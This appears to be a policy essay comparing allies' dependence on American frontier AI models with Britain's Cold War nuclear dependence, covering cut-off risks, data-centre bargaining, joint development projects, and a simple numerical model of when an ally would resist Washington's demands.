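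An ally in this position has less autonomy than Britain had, especially in a crisis. Nuclear leverage worked too slowly to matter much when London had to decide within days. A prime minister who relied on an American model to protect power stations from hackers would have to consider the risk of losing it within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski think this is mostly a future danger, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems. But an ally would lose more from a cut-off as the models improved.

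Access that is easy to end is also easy to restore. Ending the MDA would have broken up joint work that took years to build, whereas Anthropic's customers began to get their models back in under three weeks. A short interruption does less harm to an ally, but it also does less harm to Washington. Small measures that did Washington little harm changed British policy more often than threats to end nuclear help altogether.

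Suppliers of AI can also reduce access without ending it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a future in which the leading power rarely cuts off supply but subtly manipulates it, as big oil producers have done. *Import Imperatives*, by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a similar comparison. Leicht, who writes about strategy for middle powers, meaning the richer countries outside the United States and China, points out that a developer can always plead a shortage of computing power and that nobody can stockpile AI capability.

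The faster pace of change in AI weakens the ally's bargaining position. Britain has had to negotiate for a new missile only a few times since 1958, while AI companies now replace their best models within months. American pressure on Britain worked best when Britain was about to buy, and with AI an ally is nearly always about to buy. Washington can withhold the next model without cutting off the one the ally already uses, as it did to AISI in September. Each new model also gives AISI another chance to be useful, but the institute probably needs access to the model more than the developer needs another tester.

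### Two gatekeepers and many customers

Britain had a treaty with a notice period, while AISI's arrangement with the companies is voluntary. Even under the treaty, the Americans could share less without notice, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* advises countries that align with a superpower to get written access guarantees that include the conditions for suspension. These would protect an ally from a sudden cut-off, but probably not from officials who were slow to answer.

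AISI has begun to build the kind of working ties with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that British weapon scientists had under the MDA. On 23 July the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The White House still made its September request, so these ties had not yet brought Britain much benefit.

Dealing with companies gives an ally more influence over the product than Britain had over Trident. Anthropic repaired the safeguards that AISI had helped to break, though no law or minister compelled it to. But the company's agreement is no longer enough, because Washington can overrule it. Buying from several developers protects an ally against high prices and bankruptcies, but not against an American order, because the American developers are all subject to the same government. Woodward and Rogoyski add that private companies owe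 duties to shareholders and creditors, which makes their assurances to foreign governments even less credible.

The AI companies have money at stake and influence in Washington, so they might lobby for their foreign customers. But in 1992, even the president and the American weapons laboratories could not stop Congress from halting nuclear testing.

Britain's nuclear access was nearly exclusive, whereas AI companies sell the same models worldwide, so cutting off one medium-sized ally would cost them little. Leicht's *Cut Off*, published before the June order, explains why buyers have less power over these companies than they had over sellers of ordinary software. Microsoft could serve another country at almost no extra cost, but each new user of a frontier model takes up scarce computing capacity that somebody else would pay for. Exempting one ally also invites requests from the rest, which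 was one reason Eisenhower would not renew Truman's promise of consultation. A single ally should therefore expect less influence than Britain had, though a large group of customers could have more if its members stayed united.

### What allies could withhold

The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, passes on a list of what such a group would control, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines make advanced chips, as well as South Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. Britain is listed for its talent and security expertise, which Washington would find easier to do without than ASML's machines.

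Chip-making equipment gives allies their greatest power to hurt the United States, a power Britain never had, but using it would also hurt them. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls using it "economically suicidal", though it says desperate governments might try. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American protection against China, which a quarrel over AI access could put at risk.

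Data centres look more promising. Leicht suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy and sites in return for guaranteed access to the best models. A company that broke the bargain would lose the electricity supply to an expensive building, so it would lobby against any order from Washington to break it. Speed is valuable in such a deal, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build.

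Data centres in allied countries resemble Christmas Island and the British airfields, but the host has an added advantage because the investor cannot easily withdraw its money. The host would still have the most bargaining power before construction, when the company wants a site it does not yet have. Afterwards the host could cut off the electricity, but that would not enable it to use the model.

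Allies have used access to their markets less than any other asset. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Like AISI, almost every evaluation body was set up without power to act on its findings.

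Leicht thinks stronger laws would achieve little. He believes no American government will let foreigners decide how American companies develop AI, and that a developer that found a European rule burdensome could quickly get Washington's help. He would rather see middle powers prepare for misuse and job losses at home. Schwab and colleagues answer that nobody could judge his argument without first recording which duties these countries had imposed. They agree that middle powers cannot individually write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but think these countries can build the means to carry out such treaties.

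Part of this disagreement is about engineering. If a company can comply with European rules through extra paperwork, it can sell the same model everywhere and ignore European preferences elsewhere. If a rule requires changes to the model itself, making a separate version for each market may cost more than applying the change worldwide. Schwab and colleagues report both arguments, and the second describes a kind of influence that has no parallel in Britain's purchase of missiles. A market the size of the EU's could plausibly have this influence, but Britain alone probably could not.

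### Who would decide in a joint project

Allies might help build frontier models instead of buying them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the large technology companies would build the models together. The allies would supply chips, energy and researchers, and would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

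Belfield considers whether the partners could decide by consensus, by majority vote, as the IAEA's General Conference does, or by votes weighted partly by money, as the International Monetary Fund does. All three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the American government would decide after notifying or consulting the others. The allies could still object, or leave and take their contributions with them. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which what partners pay places them in one of three tiers, which affects how soon they get the aircraft.

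This would give allies about as much formal say as Britain had over American bombs after 1948, though their threat to leave would be stronger. Belfield argues that Washington would have to keep most partners broadly content or lose them. That seems right while the project still needs their money and chips, but is less clear once the computers are running, particularly as he would put them in the United States.

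He also says that Britain and Canada had no part in the Manhattan Project's decisions, but this overlooks the consent clause in the Quebec Agreement. The clause shows that Washington has granted a formal vote before, while it had the stronger programme. However, it lapsed in less than five years, so it is weak evidence that allies can rely on such a vote.

### Whether to buy or to build

Leicht has argued both for buying access and for building an independent model. His case for buying starts from close competition between countries, in which he expects firms with weaker AI to lose business to firms with better AI, and attackers to use models close to the best. Since he thinks no middle power can catch up, he wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with several American developers, keep some secure computing capacity at home, and perhaps support a developer such as France's Mistral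 as a fallback for Europe. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could lead in using frontier AI in their governments and economies.

Satellite navigation is the best counterexample, because it shows that a government can be unwilling to trust a seller even when buying is cheap. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone made European allies pay for their own system, Galileo.

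Writing after the June order, Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a coalition could build a competitive frontier developer for about $500 billion over four years. It would need roughly 3 million advanced chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain could be relied on to join, because Washington could offer it data centres and an exemption from export controls to stay out. If he is right, Britain's closeness to Washington would weaken the allied project most likely to reduce its dependence on the United States.

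Leicht invites sceptics to read the plan as proof that it could never work, and he made much of their case himself. He told Tom Reed in June 2026 that the project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, which do much of the work in today's laboratories. Washington could withhold both, or retaliate over tariffs and intelligence. He also reckoned that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. *The Future's Not Set* argues in reply that a coalition formed only to bargain for access could fail in the same way, with the Americans drawing its members away one by one, so the difficulty of holding allies together is not in itself a reason to prefer buying.

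British nuclear history gives some support to the case for allies building their own frontier AI, since Britain's bomb helped it regain American assistance in 1958. But the circumstances are less favourable for AI. Leicht's coalition would have to buy its chips from the Americans, whereas Britain did not have to buy the means of making its bomb from them. A government that restricted Fable 5 because users might misuse it is unlikely to want to export chips for a foreign equivalent it could not control.

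Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something more modest. They calculate that a determined state can always build last year's model, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. It can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make up the trained system. On a simulated company network where a full break-in takes 32 steps, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 17. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 would be a serious fallback, though the country would need at least 64 specialised chips to run it as the developer recommends.

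Britain is already spending on public computing, testing and a national open-weight model. Its largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws about 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is chiefly diplomatic, because no amount of domestic spending will guarantee access to American models.

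### Trading a frontier programme for access

Washington could offer an ally full access to its models if the ally gave up its own frontier programme. Britain never had to accept quite this bargain, although Macmillan cancelled Blue Streak once Washington had offered him Skybolt. The United Arab Emirates has come closer by accepting limits on its technological cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

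The earlier model of compliance can show what the ally would be giving up, again with invented numbers. Access is worth 10 a month. If access ended, the ally would need four months to replace it with its own programme and ten months without one, so it would lose 40 or 100. Some time after the bargain, Washington asks for a policy change that would leave the ally 20 worse off, and the ally sees a 0.3 chance that refusing will end its access. As in the earlier example, the ally refuses if it has the programme and complies if it does not.

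The programme protects the ally only if it is likely to work. If *s* is its chance of success, the average loss from a cut-off is 100 − 60*s*, and the ally refuses when

0.3 × (100 − 60*s*) < 20,

which requires *s* to be above about 0.56. Leicht would put most national programmes far below that. An ally with a hopeless programme gives up little by cancelling it, but Washington then has little reason to pay for the cancellation.

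Extra terms could restore some of the ally's position. It should ask for them before it disbands its research team, while Washington still wants something from it.

| What the ally has | Chance of cut-off | Loss if cut off | Expected loss | Response to a demand costing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own working programme | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | refuses |
| Access alone | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | complies |
| Access with four months' notice | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | refuses |
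| Access and a new copy of the weights | 0.3 | 45 | 13.5 | refuses |
| Access and a five-month-old copy | 0.3 | 85 | 25.5 | complies |
| Access and an advisory seat | 0.25 | 100 | 25 | complies |

A right to notice helps because the ally can look for a substitute while the service continues. Here it needs more than three months' notice, and four is enough. But the right only helps if the ally believes Washington will honour it. If the ally put the chance of that at half, its average loss from refusing would be 80 and it would comply. It would need to be more than five-sixths confident to refuse, which is a lot to expect after the June order.

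An ally that held the weights locally would not depend on a promise in the same way, because it could keep running its copy. The table assumes that a new copy is as good as the service and loses a tenth of its original value each month as better models appear. On those assumptions, the copy protects the ally only if it is no more than about two months old when the cut-off comes. The developer would therefore have to keep delivering new weights, and Washington could hold up any delivery. Developers would also resist, because thieves might steal the weights from a poorly guarded data centre. Even so, an ally whose deliveries stopped would lose its position gradually, as Britain would have done with Trident.

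An advisory seat on a board that approves releases leaves the loss from a cut-off at 100, so it protects the ally only if the ally's arguments change American decisions. To bring the chance of a cut-off below 0.2, the ally would have to persuade Washington not to impose more than a third of the cut-offs it otherwise would, and British advice seldom had that much effect in Cold War crises. Yet the seat is the only one of the three terms that gives the ally direct influence over what American companies release to everyone else. An ally that mainly wanted autonomy should ask for the weights, while one that wanted a say in AI governance might reasonably prefer the seat.

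The seat would be worth far more if it carried a veto that the Americans could not ignore. Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after every partner had approved it cryptographically. This would be the closest AI equivalent of the two keys on the Thor missiles. It would have a similar limit, because requiring approval on the shared chips would not stop an American company from training its next model on its own.
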